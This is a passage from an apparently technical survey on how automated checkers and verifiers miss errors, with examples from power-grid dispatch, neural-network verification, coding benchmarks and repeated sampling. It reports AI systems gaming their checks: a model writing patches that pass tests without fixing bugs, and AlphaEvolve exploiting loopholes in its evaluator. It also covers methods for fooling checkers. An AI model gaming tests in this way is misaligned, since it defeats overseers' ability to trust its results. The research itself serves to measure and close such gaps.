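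Malik's results are weak evidence for shields in general. The outage test has 20 episodes, the tables give no error ranges, and the paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures. The "shield only" row is also hard to interpret because the paper describes that row's policy as random in one place and as a trained flat policy in another.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) ran a more thorough test in robot navigation for *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 250 policies on each of two tasks and examined the five best on each. On the simpler task, none of the five collided with anything in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs that would make each one collide. In a separate comparison, the five had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and zero with one. The shield overrode 5.3% to 11.0% of their actions.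 Its replacement actions had to satisfy the safety specification, unlike a fixed "do nothing" action.

The protection had a computing overhead of 31 to 40 times. Corsi and colleagues reduce this overhead by first proving in which regions of the input space the policy is safe, then running the shield only outside them. Like any certificate, the map of safe regions applies to only one trained network.

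### Policies trained behind a shield

If a shield is active during training, the policy learns to control the system and the shield together. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore treat the shielded system as a new environment and prove that ordinary learning methods converge in it as usual. The best policy for that environment may perform badly without the shield.

The way training assigns rewards partly determines how much the policy comes to rely on the shield. If a blocked action earns the reward of its safe replacement, as in one scheme that Alshiekh and colleagues consider, training doesn't discourage unsafe proposals and can even encourage them. For example, if the shield calls a conventional solver whose solution earns 10, and the best safe action the policy can propose itself earns 8, the policy gains 2 by triggering the shield. A penalty for each veto removes this incentive if it is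 larger than that gain.

The policy also learns less while the shield is acting. Anderson and colleagues explain that the shield's action doesn't depend on the neural network, so its outcome provides no useful information for improving the network. In their analysis, the bound on how far the learned controllers fall short of the best one grows with the probability that the shield intervenes.

Some indirect evidence suggests that policies adapt to their shields. When Brorholt and colleagues first updated the shield, after 1,000 episodes, rewards fell in three of the five tasks and recovered as the policy adjusted to the new shield. This shows that the policy had adapted to the old shield, but not how dangerous the policy would be without a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues don't test what happens if the shield is switched off after training. A direct test would train one policy with a shield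 and one without, then run both unshielded in a simulator and count the violations.

Veto rates are easier to collect but ambiguous. In Malik's outage test, the shield vetoed about 15% of the flat policy's actions and about one in 800 of the hierarchical policy's. A high rate can mean that the policy is unsafe, that the shield is too strict, or that the fallback fails to solve a single problem. If the shield replaces a vetoed action with "do nothing" and the grid barely changes, the policy may propose the same action at the next step and be vetoed again. The 23.6 vetoes per episode could therefore reflect many separate dangers or a few long runs of repeated vetoes.

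A low veto rate is less reassuring when the shield is less strict. In the power-plant example, a one-step check issues no veto before the plant shuts down, and by the time an action would fail the check, no safe action is left. Developers can learn more by recording what happens after each veto and replaying the rejected actions in a simulator to see how many would have broken a limit. If the share of such actions rises during training while the shield stays the same, that would suggest the policy is coming to rely on the shield.

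## What a checker leaves unchecked

As in the scalding water example, even a sound checker can permit harm. A coverage gap is a way to cause harm that falls outside the checker's specification, its model or the cases it covers. Gaps also arise when the checker's code is wrong, or when it only tries a sample of cases without a proof, as most software tests do.

### Missing conditions

Two parallel lines, each with a 100-megawatt limit, bring 140 megawatts into a town, 70 on each line. Both lines are within their limits, so an optimal power flow check accepts the dispatch. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 140 megawatts, which exceeds its limit. The check was correct for the intact grid, but its specification didn't cover outages.

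A steady-state check also ignores how fast generators can change their output. A plant may pass at 100 megawatts now and at 160 in the next five-minute interval, even if it can add only 5 megawatts a minute. The check doesn't cover dynamic stability either, meaning whether generators settle down again after a sudden fault. Shields that look only one step ahead can similarly miss problems that arise later.

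Security-constrained OPF adds outages to the specification. In simplified form, it is

$$\min_{x,\,z}\ \text{cost}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\in\mathcal F_0,\qquad z_c\in\mathcal F_c\ \text{ and }\ |z_c-x|\le r_c\ \text{ for every outage } c.$$

Here $x$ is the dispatch on the intact grid, and $\mathcal F_0$ is the set of dispatches that meet that grid's limits. After outage $c$, the operator can move the generators to new settings $z_c$, but by no more than $r_c$. The new settings must be in $\mathcal F_c$, the set that meets the damaged grid's limits. Most US grid operators require "N-1" security, which means the dispatch must withstand any single outage.

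The number of cases grows quickly if several components can fail together. With $n$ components, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples. The grid studied in *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Donti, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) has 4,622 nodes and 6,133 possible single outages, which gives 18.8 million double and 38.4 billion triple outages. At a millisecond per case, checking one dispatch would take about 6 seconds for the single outages, 5 hours for the double and more than 14 months for the triple.

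Their method repeatedly searches for the most damaging combination of outages, rather than going through the list, and adjusts the dispatch to withstand it. This took 21 minutes on a laptop, but the search can miss the worst combination, so the result comes with no proof. The team then spent several days counting limit violations in randomly chosen outages for three dispatches: one from ordinary OPF, one from a solver that plans for single outages, and their own.

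| Simultaneous outages | Possible cases | Cases tested | Ordinary OPF | Single-outage solver | Donti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6,133 | 6,133 | 59 | 37 | 36 |
| Two | 18.8 million | 359,712 | 10,572 | 4,005 | 3,580 |
| Three | 38.4 billion | 428,730 | 4,086 | 5,391 | 1,122 |

The dispatch planned for single outages had about a third more violations under triple outages than the ordinary dispatch did. So a plan that protects against the listed cases can do worse in unlisted ones.

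The table is weaker evidence of how dangerous triple outages are. The team tested only about one in 90,000 of them, and ordinary OPF had fewer violations per triple outage than per double outage. That is odd, since every triple outage contains three double outages, and it suggests the two samples aren't comparable. Donti and colleagues also doubt that any single dispatch could be secure against every triple outage, because losing three components can often cut off an area that can't supply itself.

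### A model that leaves out part of the physics

In the DC model, whatever power enters a line at one end leaves it at the other. If we add up the balance equations for all buses, the line flows cancel and total generation equals total demand. Real lines have resistance and lose some power as heat:

$$\sum_i p_i=\sum_i d_i\ \ \text{(DC)},\qquad \sum_i p_i=\sum_i d_i+\text{losses}\ \ \text{(AC)}.$$

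Losses are above zero whenever power flows, so no dispatch can satisfy both the DC balance equation, which ignores losses, and the AC equation, which includes them. This is the core of the proof in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (Baker, 2019). On a grid with 1,000 megawatts of demand and 2% losses, every DC dispatch is 20 megawatts short. The slack generator normally makes up the difference, and if it can't, customers may face brownouts or outages. Baker argues that scheduling extra generation to cover the losses doesn't fully solve the problem, because the DC solution still assumes that every voltage equals its base value.

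Liu and colleagues' exact projection on the linear model therefore leaves a large gap, because none of the repaired dispatches satisfied the AC equations.

In *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, Johnson and Shin (2026) measure how far such dispatches are from valid ones. They look for the smallest set of generators whose real power must change for all AC equations and limits to hold. Across a public library of test grids, these generators made up 15.6% of total capacity on average, and the corrected dispatch cost 1.10% more than the AC-OPF solution. On a 6,515-bus grid, 152 generators had to change output, and the extra cost was 1.95%.

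These are best-case estimates, since the method also adjusts voltages and reactive power freely, and operators' own procedures may cost more. But the method picks the generators with a rule of thumb, so a smaller set might have been enough.

A full AC model can leave a similar gap if the solver stops too early. Johnson and Shin ran AC-OPF with a relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-8}$. To make the looser solutions valid, they had to adjust generators with 6.1% of capacity, which raised the cost by 0.42%.

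Operators also need to know how close the grid is to having no valid dispatch. *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible* (Chevalier and Wheeler, 2025) looks for the smallest change in demand that leaves DC-OPF without a solution. For the two 60-megawatt generators in the earlier repair example, with demand at 100 megawatts, that change is an increase of 20 megawatts. On a real network, the smallest change is hard to find because many combinations of line and generator limits can become the bottleneck.

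Their method finds upper and lower bounds on the smallest load change that makes the problem unsolvable. Any load change that makes it unsolvable gives an upper bound. For the lower bound, they construct a rule for adjusting the generators that provably copes with every load change up to a certain size. The lower bound is needed because a solver can find the smallest change without proving that it is the smallest. On a 14-bus grid, a standard solver found the right answer, but after an hour it still hadn't ruled out a far smaller change.

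This margin comes from the DC model, and the real margin can be smaller. If losses equaled 2% of demand, the two generators could meet demand of only about 117.6 megawatts, so the margin would shrink from 20 megawatts to 17.6.

### Inputs outside the range, and wrong measurements

Before relying on a certificate, a system can test whether every measured input lies in the certified range, but the measurements may be wrong. If faulty meters report 100 megawatts when the town is drawing 118, the reading passes the range test and the dispatch (60, 40) meets every limit, but the grid is 18 megawatts short. A second checker that reads the same meters would also miss the shortfall.

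Small errors can also grow before they reach the checker. Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, altered the inputs to a neural network that forecasts the electricity use of a simulated office building. They had no access to the network. Changing the temperature settings by an average of 0.35% and the occupancy figures by 2.44% raised the forecast error from 5.3% to 25.9%. Each altered value could look ordinary. However, the test covers only one building, and unrelated errors in thousands of buildings would partly cancel out.

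A learned checker can fail even on correct data. An operator might screen dispatches with a neural network instead of the full power-flow calculation. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, searched for settings on a 14-bus grid at which such a network predicts an allowed voltage (0.94 per unit or more) but the true equations give 0.90 or less. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts. It usually had to change no more than two settings of an ordinary training example, and in one case changing a single voltage by 0.04 per unit was enough.

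All these inputs were within the grid's operating limits. Many had several voltages close to the lower limit, and Parker suggests adding more such cases to the training data. The network's ordinary error figures did not reveal the problem. Its largest mean squared error on 48,600 training examples was 0.0004, but its average on the inputs found by the searches was 0.7. Operators could measure this gap by running the full power-flow calculation on a sample of the accepted dispatches, including some near the edges of the allowed range.

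### Errors in the checker's own arithmetic

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ comes out as 0 because the computer rounds away the 1. The 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, since $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1 in both formats. A neural network adds up thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

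Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such differences can invalidate a proof. They used MIPVerify, which checks image classifiers with a mixed-integer program and had "proved" that no small change to certain images would alter the network's classification. They searched for counterexamples in 320 cases (64 images, with five ways of running the network) and found them in 82. They had adjusted the brightness of each image until the network barely passed the check, so the failure rate for ordinary images would be much lower.

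Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behavior depends on rounding. One of them classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested eight verification tools, in ten configurations, on these networks. Every configuration missed the behavior that depended on precision. Every configuration also missed the best-hidden behavior that depended on the order of addition, although no computing environment they tried triggered it. Most of these tools correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic, but not in the arithmetic the deployed program uses.

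For an honestly trained grid network, rounding errors are tiny compared with a proved upper bound on voltage of 0.35 per unit. They become serious when the network's developer has a reason to deceive the checker.

Jia and Rinard warn that adding a safety margin guarantees nothing, because someone can design a network that magnifies its own rounding errors. They suggest rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but this is safe only for the implementation that the tool models. Another option is to restrict the network to coarse steps, so that rounding removes the numerical errors. Szász and colleagues add that bound propagation would be reliable if it exactly copied the deployed program's precision and order of operations, and if that order never changed.

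Later work tries to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight tools that analyze the network's code and notes that they scale poorly to large networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is another attempt.

Developers can also test the verifiers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. A tool that "proves" one of these networks safe is unsound, but passing the test doesn't prove that a tool is sound. The annual verification competition included a version of this test in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues describe an expanded one for 2026.

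### Tests that sample behavior

Most software has no proof of correctness. Developers run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a pass covers only those inputs. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI coding, works this way. It gives a model a report of a real bug and accepts the model's patch if the project's tests pass.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had an AI model write patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. In the November version of the audit, a known-incorrect patch passed on 11 of the 49 sampled tasks (22.4%). On three other tasks, the only passing patches turned out to be the correct fix. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of automatic checkers by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites the audit's earlier figure of 28.5%.

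With a newer model writing the patches, the figure rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The tests were the same, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on what counts as wrong. Rajan counted any patch that passed but behaved differently from the reference fix on some input. If only inputs described in the bug report count, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. All 49 tasks came from two software projects, so other projects could give quite different results.

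Incomplete tests also let through bad patches when nobody has asked a model to write bad ones. Rajan examined 873 passing patches from the data used to train a coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and most of the other differences to be harmless. One of the wrong fixes removed a login service's requirement for an encrypted connection.

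Different audits of the same tests can give very different results. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 36 of 106 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark gave full marks to the reference fix with one piece missing. Rajan's attacker, which had only one attempt at each task, succeeded on 9 of 112. *Veritas* also describes a checker for scientific work that accepted a survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times.

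Tests can also be too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from the SWE-Gym training collection and judged that 1,091 had tests that could reject a valid fix. Adding more tests can make this worse. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the extra tests that an AI model wrote to catch bad patches also rejected the correct patch.

### Why one percentage can't describe coverage

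On the 4,622-node grid, checking the intact grid and each single-component outage covers 6,134 of about 38.4 billion cases with up to three outages, or 0.000016%. If each component has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of being out of service at any moment, the check covers the grid's actual condition about 87% of the time. But it covers none of the triple outages that an attacker could cause by disabling any three components.

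Each of these numbers is correct for a different way of weighting the cases. The 87% also depends on lines failing independently, but a storm can take out many at once. Optimizing the proposer hard can shift the weights again, towards cases where the proposer gains.

Missing conditions are even harder to account for, because nobody can calculate what share of unlisted hazards a checker covers. A more useful report would list the outages and equations the checker includes, the certified input range, and the exact software and numerical precision. For tests, Rajan recommends naming the attacker and repeating the attack several times.

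### What it costs to close the gaps

Safety margins are simple, but they use up capacity. The two parallel lines into the town can carry only 100 megawatts between them, half their combined limit, so that either line can carry the full load if the other fails. A margin also works only if someone can estimate the size of the error it has to absorb. Keeping five percent of line capacity spare may cover losses that the DC model leaves out, but it does not keep a generator stable after a fault.

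More detailed models take more computing time, though less than they used to. Johnson and Shin cite an AC-OPF calculation on 78,484 buses that took about 390 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. Sixteen seconds fits easily into a five-minute market interval, so there is less and less reason to accept the DC model's gap for a single dispatch. Choosing which power plants to switch on under the full AC equations remains an open problem, and each added outage brings another set of equations.

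Making a network's arithmetic fully repeatable also slows the network down. *TAO* (2025), a system for checking neural-network computations that someone else has run, avoids this slowdown by accepting results within a set tolerance for each operation, so deviations within that tolerance go unchecked.

Independent audits mainly require skilled labor. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes how the maintainers of a coding benchmark repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. According to Rajan, this took 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes for each affected task. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks, with one attempt at each, and a bad patch still passed on 23 of them.

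AI models can do some of this work cheaply, but someone has to run the repaired tests. In Rajan's first audit, an AI judge that read the new tests without running them classified seven faulty tasks as repaired. When Rajan ran those tests on the correct and incorrect patches, only one of the seven repairs worked. The computer checks for the whole SWE-bench part of the audit cost \$14.36 in model fees and took a few hours of processing.

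## How search finds the checker's mistakes

Suppose a checker still has gaps and stays fixed while the proposer searches for something it will accept. The risk that the checker accepts a wrong proposal depends on its error rates, how often the proposer is right, and how many times the proposer tries.

### How many accepted proposals are wrong

Let $p$ be the share of proposals that are correct, $t$ the share of correct proposals that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong proposals that it accepts. Of all proposals, $pt$ are correct and accepted, and $(1-p)f$ are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted proposals that are wrong is therefore

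$$w=\frac{(1-p)f}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a checker accepts every correct proposal and only 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of accepted proposals are wrong if the proposer is right half the time, about 50% if it is right 1% of the time, and about 91% if it is right 0.1% of the time. In the last case, a thousand proposals contain on average one correct proposal, which passes, and 999 wrong ones, of which about ten pass.

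To keep $w$ below 1% for a proposer that is right 0.1% of the time, $f$ must be below about 1 in 100,000. Confirming this with 95% confidence requires testing the checker on about 300,000 wrong proposals with no false acceptances. The test proposals must also resemble those the proposer will produce later. If $f$ is exactly zero, $w$ is zero however rarely the proposer is right, and extra attempts do no harm. A sound checker achieves this only if its specification and model cover everything its designers intended.

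For a given proposer, $w$ depends only on the ratio $f/t$, so a stricter threshold lowers $w$ only if it cuts $f$ by a larger factor than $t$. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested this with reward models, which are neural networks that score answers. The proposer, a small Llama model, answered 414 hard questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and was right 12% of the time. With its threshold set to accept 5% of wrong answers, one reward model also accepted only about 5% of correct ones, so acceptance was no evidence that an answer was correct. With an average of two attempts per question, the system accepted a correct answer for 1.0% of the questions and a wrong one for 7.8%. About 89% of accepted answers were therefore wrong, close to the 88% that the formula gives.

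A better reward model on hard mathematics problems accepted 54% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. About 36% of the accepted answers were still wrong, because the proposer was right only 13% of the time.

### Trying again until something passes

Many systems let the proposer try again after a rejection and use the first proposal that passes. At $f=0.1\%$, a thousand independent wrong attempts have a 63% chance of at least one false acceptance, as mentioned earlier.

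If every attempt at a task has the same chances, retrying doesn't change $w$, but it turns rejections into acceptances. The table shows the outcomes for $p=1\%$, $f=1\%$ and $t=1$.

| Attempts allowed | Correct proposal accepted | Wrong proposal accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 10 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 100 | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If the fallback is safe, the system is safe 99% of the time with one attempt and only half the time with a thousand. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for the chance of ending up with a correct proposal after $n$ attempts:

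$$S_n=\frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right),\qquad s=pt+(1-p)f.$$

Here $s$ is the chance that a single attempt passes. The first factor equals $1-w$ and is an upper limit on success, however many attempts are made.

Real attempts are often not independent. A language model may keep giving the same wrong answer, and a deterministic checker that has rejected an answer once will reject it every time. The false-acceptance rate can also differ between tasks. If $f$ averages 0.1% because the checker accepts everything on one task in a thousand and makes no mistakes on the rest, a thousand wrong attempts at a randomly chosen task have only a 0.1% chance of producing a false acceptance. The chance would be 63% if attempts were independent and every task had the same rate. Iyengar found a milder version of this pattern in programming-competition problems, where the public tests accepted no wrong programs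 on most problems but had a high false-acceptance rate on a few.

For blind retries, a calculation from the average $f$ therefore tends to overstate the risk. It can understate the risk if the proposer learns from each rejection, because later attempts may be more likely to pass the checker wrongly.

### Why late acceptances are less trustworthy

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described a ceiling on what weak models can gain from repeated attempts, which some researchers hoped would let them match strong models. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with its original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to judge whether programs were actually correct. One wrong program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers. For some weaker models, even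 the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of further attempts would let those models match it.

They also found that false acceptances became more common as the number of attempts grew. Each attempt is drawn in the same way, but the proposer solves the easy tasks early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones.

Suppose the proposer is right 50% of the time on half of the tasks and 0.1% of the time on the other half, with $f=1\%$ and $t=1$ throughout. Of the proposals accepted on the first attempt, 3% are wrong, compared with 24% on the fifth and 83% on the tenth. If a wrong acceptance does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting is worthwhile only while $w$ is below 20%, so the system should stop after four attempts. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiment, with the same ratio of harm to benefit, the best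 number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though they counted computing as free.

Real tasks can split in much the same way. According to Iyengar, one Llama model solved an average of 27% of mathematics problems per attempt. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

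In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts re-check mathematics solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong for problems that needed two attempts before anything passed, 35% for those that needed three or four, and 49% for those that needed five to eight. The paper focuses mainly on lucky guesses, in which the final answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. Two language models that judged the same kind of solutions also found more errors when problems had needed more attempts, but they found far fewer overall than the experts did. For problems that needed five to eight attempts, they judged 24% and 13% of the solutions wrong.

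The increase is slower than a constant $f$ would produce. Rao and colleagues assume that a problem first solved on attempt $N$ has a pass rate of $1/N$. Under that assumption, a rate of 28% at two attempts should rise to 56% at three. A few attempts give only a rough estimate of a problem's pass rate, which may explain much of the difference.

Problems that the proposer can't solve are the extreme case, because every accepted answer is wrong. Bae simulated a small model on 128 mathematics problems, 64% of which it had never solved in 10,000 stored samples. With a budget of 16 attempts per problem, a 5% false-acceptance rate led the checker to accept a wrong answer on most of the unsolved problems. It also cut the benefit of directing attempts to the more solvable problems from 11.1 percentage points to 0.6. A checker that wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers caused no such loss, because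 the model could usually produce another correct answer.

Bae also surveyed 221 papers on dividing computing effort among problems and found at least 13 that give the hardest problems the most attempts. When the checker is imperfect, its acceptances are least reliable on those problems.

### Stronger proposers and extra judges

Replacing the proposer with a better one raises $p$, but it can also raise $f$. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, using programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A plausible reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are closer to correct, so only more thorough tests catch them.

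This is consistent with the earlier finding that a larger share of weak models' accepted programs are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time with $f=1.5\%$, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with $f=31\%$. Then $w$ is 5.7% for the weak model and 3.3% for the strong one. But if developers give the strong model tasks it gets right only 10% of the time, and $f$ stays at 31%, about 74% of its accepted programs are wrong.

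Developers can correct for this by moving the threshold if the checker gives a score. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often. That number fell to 9 when Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to move, so developers have to measure $f$ again for each new proposer and write better tests if it is too high.

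Another common remedy is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. If each judge independently accepts 10% of wrong answers, a majority of three accepts only 2.8%. If the same 10% of wrong answers fool every judge, the vote still accepts 10%.

Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ratio $f/t$ got slightly worse, and the share of problems answered correctly barely changed. On GPQA, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64 candidate answers per question, this added 4.8 percentage points to the share of questions answered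 correctly.

### Pressure towards the limit

The checkers discussed so far accept some share of wrong proposals, wherever those proposals lie. A checker that relies on an approximate physical model makes its mistakes near the limit, where proposers that cut costs tend to end up.

Suppose a power line has a limit of 100 megawatts, and the true flow is equally likely to be 2 megawatts above or 2 megawatts below the checker's estimate. If proposals have estimated flows spread evenly from 60 to 100 megawatts, only the 5% with estimates above 98 can exceed the limit. Half of those do, so the violation rate is 2.5%. If a proposer instead pushes the estimated flow to exactly 100 megawatts to use as much cheap power as possible, the violation rate rises to 50%, even though the checker is as accurate as before.

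A proposer that selects for favorable errors does even worse. Suppose it has ten alternative dispatches, each of which would actually put 102 megawatts on the line and overload it. The checker estimates each flow at either 100 or 104 megawatts, with equal probability and independent errors, and accepts the dispatches it estimates at 100. The chance that it accepts at least one is $1-0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%.

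Engineers can protect the line with a safety margin by accepting only estimates some distance below the limit. The table shows how often the flow exceeds the limit with different margins. In the last row, the ten alternatives have the highest true flow that can still pass the check.

| Accepted proposal | No margin | 1 MW margin | 2 MW margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates spread evenly from 60 MW to the cutoff | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0% |
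| Estimate exactly at the cutoff | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One that passes out of ten alternatives | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A 1-megawatt margin halves the violation rate for the spread-out proposals. For the optimized ones, it only halves the size of the overload, so the margin has to cover the largest error.

The 2-megawatt margin takes up 2% of the line's capacity. If power from the far end of the line is \$10 per megawatt-hour cheaper than local power, the margin costs \$20 an hour when the line is full, or about \$175,000 a year if it is always full, and nothing when the line has room to spare.

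This works because no error in the example exceeds 2 megawatts. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, a dispatch at the cutoff still breaks the limit 16% of the time. The largest error in a proposal's favor averages about 5 megawatts among 100 independent errors and about 7.7 among 10,000. A margin that is large enough for one proposal can therefore be too small for a search over many.

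Something similar happens when a system generates many answers and picks the one with the highest score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat this as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, extra samples help at first and later hurt. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

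$$n^\star=e^{g^2/2}$$

samples, where $g$ is the gap between the means, $\mu_c-\mu_w$, divided by the gap between the standard deviations, $\sigma_w-\sigma_c$. With standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, $n^\star$ is about 7 if the means are 1 point apart and about 3,000 if they are 2 points apart. Beyond that, the chance of picking a correct answer falls towards zero, even though the set of candidates contains more and more correct answers.

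Yano and colleagues found that, in real reward-model scores for mathematics and programming answers, correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy rose more slowly than the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, and in some settings it eventually fell. They propose estimating the two bell curves from the scores during sampling and stopping near $n^\star$. Where accuracy fell, this method gave better answers with less computing.

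### Search aimed at the checker's errors

A search that improves its proposals step by step can find errors in the checker that random attempts almost never would. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical discovery, searches this way. A language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes running AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator. One kind of loophole appeared when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at separate points. For example, suppose a function must never be negative and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function $\cos(20\pi x)$ equals 1 at every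 tested point and falls to −1 halfway between them. A randomly chosen function would be unlikely to fit the gaps this way, but a search will tend to move toward such functions if negative values improve the score.

Users therefore need to investigate unusually good scores. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), about another AlphaEvolve project, describes apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or a defect in the scoring.

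One defense is to check the final result more strictly than the search did. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) did this for a bound on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. AlphaEvolve searched with ordinary computer arithmetic. Afterwards, the researchers converted the solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything. They replaced each logarithm, which a fraction usually can't express exactly, with a bound rounded in the safe direction. This is also a safety margin, but it is tiny because it only has to cover the rounding of the logarithms.

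The searches by Parker for settings at which a learned power-flow model misses a low voltage, described earlier, show how easy it can be to find such errors deliberately. In simplified form, each search solved

$$\min_x\ \|x-x_0\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\text{net}}(x)\ge 0.94,\quad V_{\text{true}}(x)\le 0.90,\quad L\le x\le U.$$

$x_0$ is the settings from an ordinary training example, and $\|x-x_0\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. $V_{\text{net}}$ is the neural network's prediction of the voltage at one chosen bus, and $V_{\text{true}}$ is the voltage given by the full equations, both in per unit. $L$ and $U$ are the normal operating limits. Parker ran 90 searches, targeting nine buses for each of ten training examples.

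In the 64 successful searches, the network typically reported about 0.96 while the equations gave 0.90. These searches took 14 seconds on average. The other 26 found no such settings, but some may still exist, because the solver looks only for nearby solutions and its method assumes smooth functions, while the network has many sharp bends.

A second set of searches for the largest errors anywhere within the limits found voltage errors of up to 0.08 per unit. Errors tended to be larger when the network overestimated the voltage, which is the dangerous direction for a low-voltage check. A margin of 0.08 would raise the lowest acceptable reading from 0.94 to 1.02 and reject many healthy grid states.

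Parker presents the experiment as a test of the network's robustness. Treating the search as a proposer and the network as its checker is an interpretation, and the search had advantages that an ordinary proposer lacks. It could use the network's internal calculations and the true equations, and it was designed only to find settings where the two disagreed. A proposer that sees only "accept" or "reject" would probably need many more attempts to find such settings, and one that minimizes cost would end up at them only if they were cheap. The result also comes from one network on a 14-bus grid, with the loads held fixed. Parker expects that letting the loads vary would reveal even larger errors, and only a proved bound could show how large they can get.

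## Training a policy against an imperfect checker

Repeated attempts leave the proposer as it was. Training changes it, so a mistake by the checker can affect how the model answers every later question. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats four steps:

1. The model, called the policy, samples a group of answers to one question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
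3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the most common version, answer $i$ gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers pass, each of those two scores about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong answer that passes gets the same +1.73 as a correct one.

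### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct, $f$ the false-acceptance rate and $m$ the false-rejection rate. Suppose the errors are random, so every wrong answer has the same chance $f$ of passing and every correct answer the same chance $m$ of failing. A correct answer then earns $1-m$ on average, a wrong one earns $f$, and the average over all answers is $p(1-m)+(1-p)f$. Subtracting this average gives

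$$\text{correct: }(1-p)(1-f-m),\qquad \text{wrong: }-p\,(1-f-m).$$

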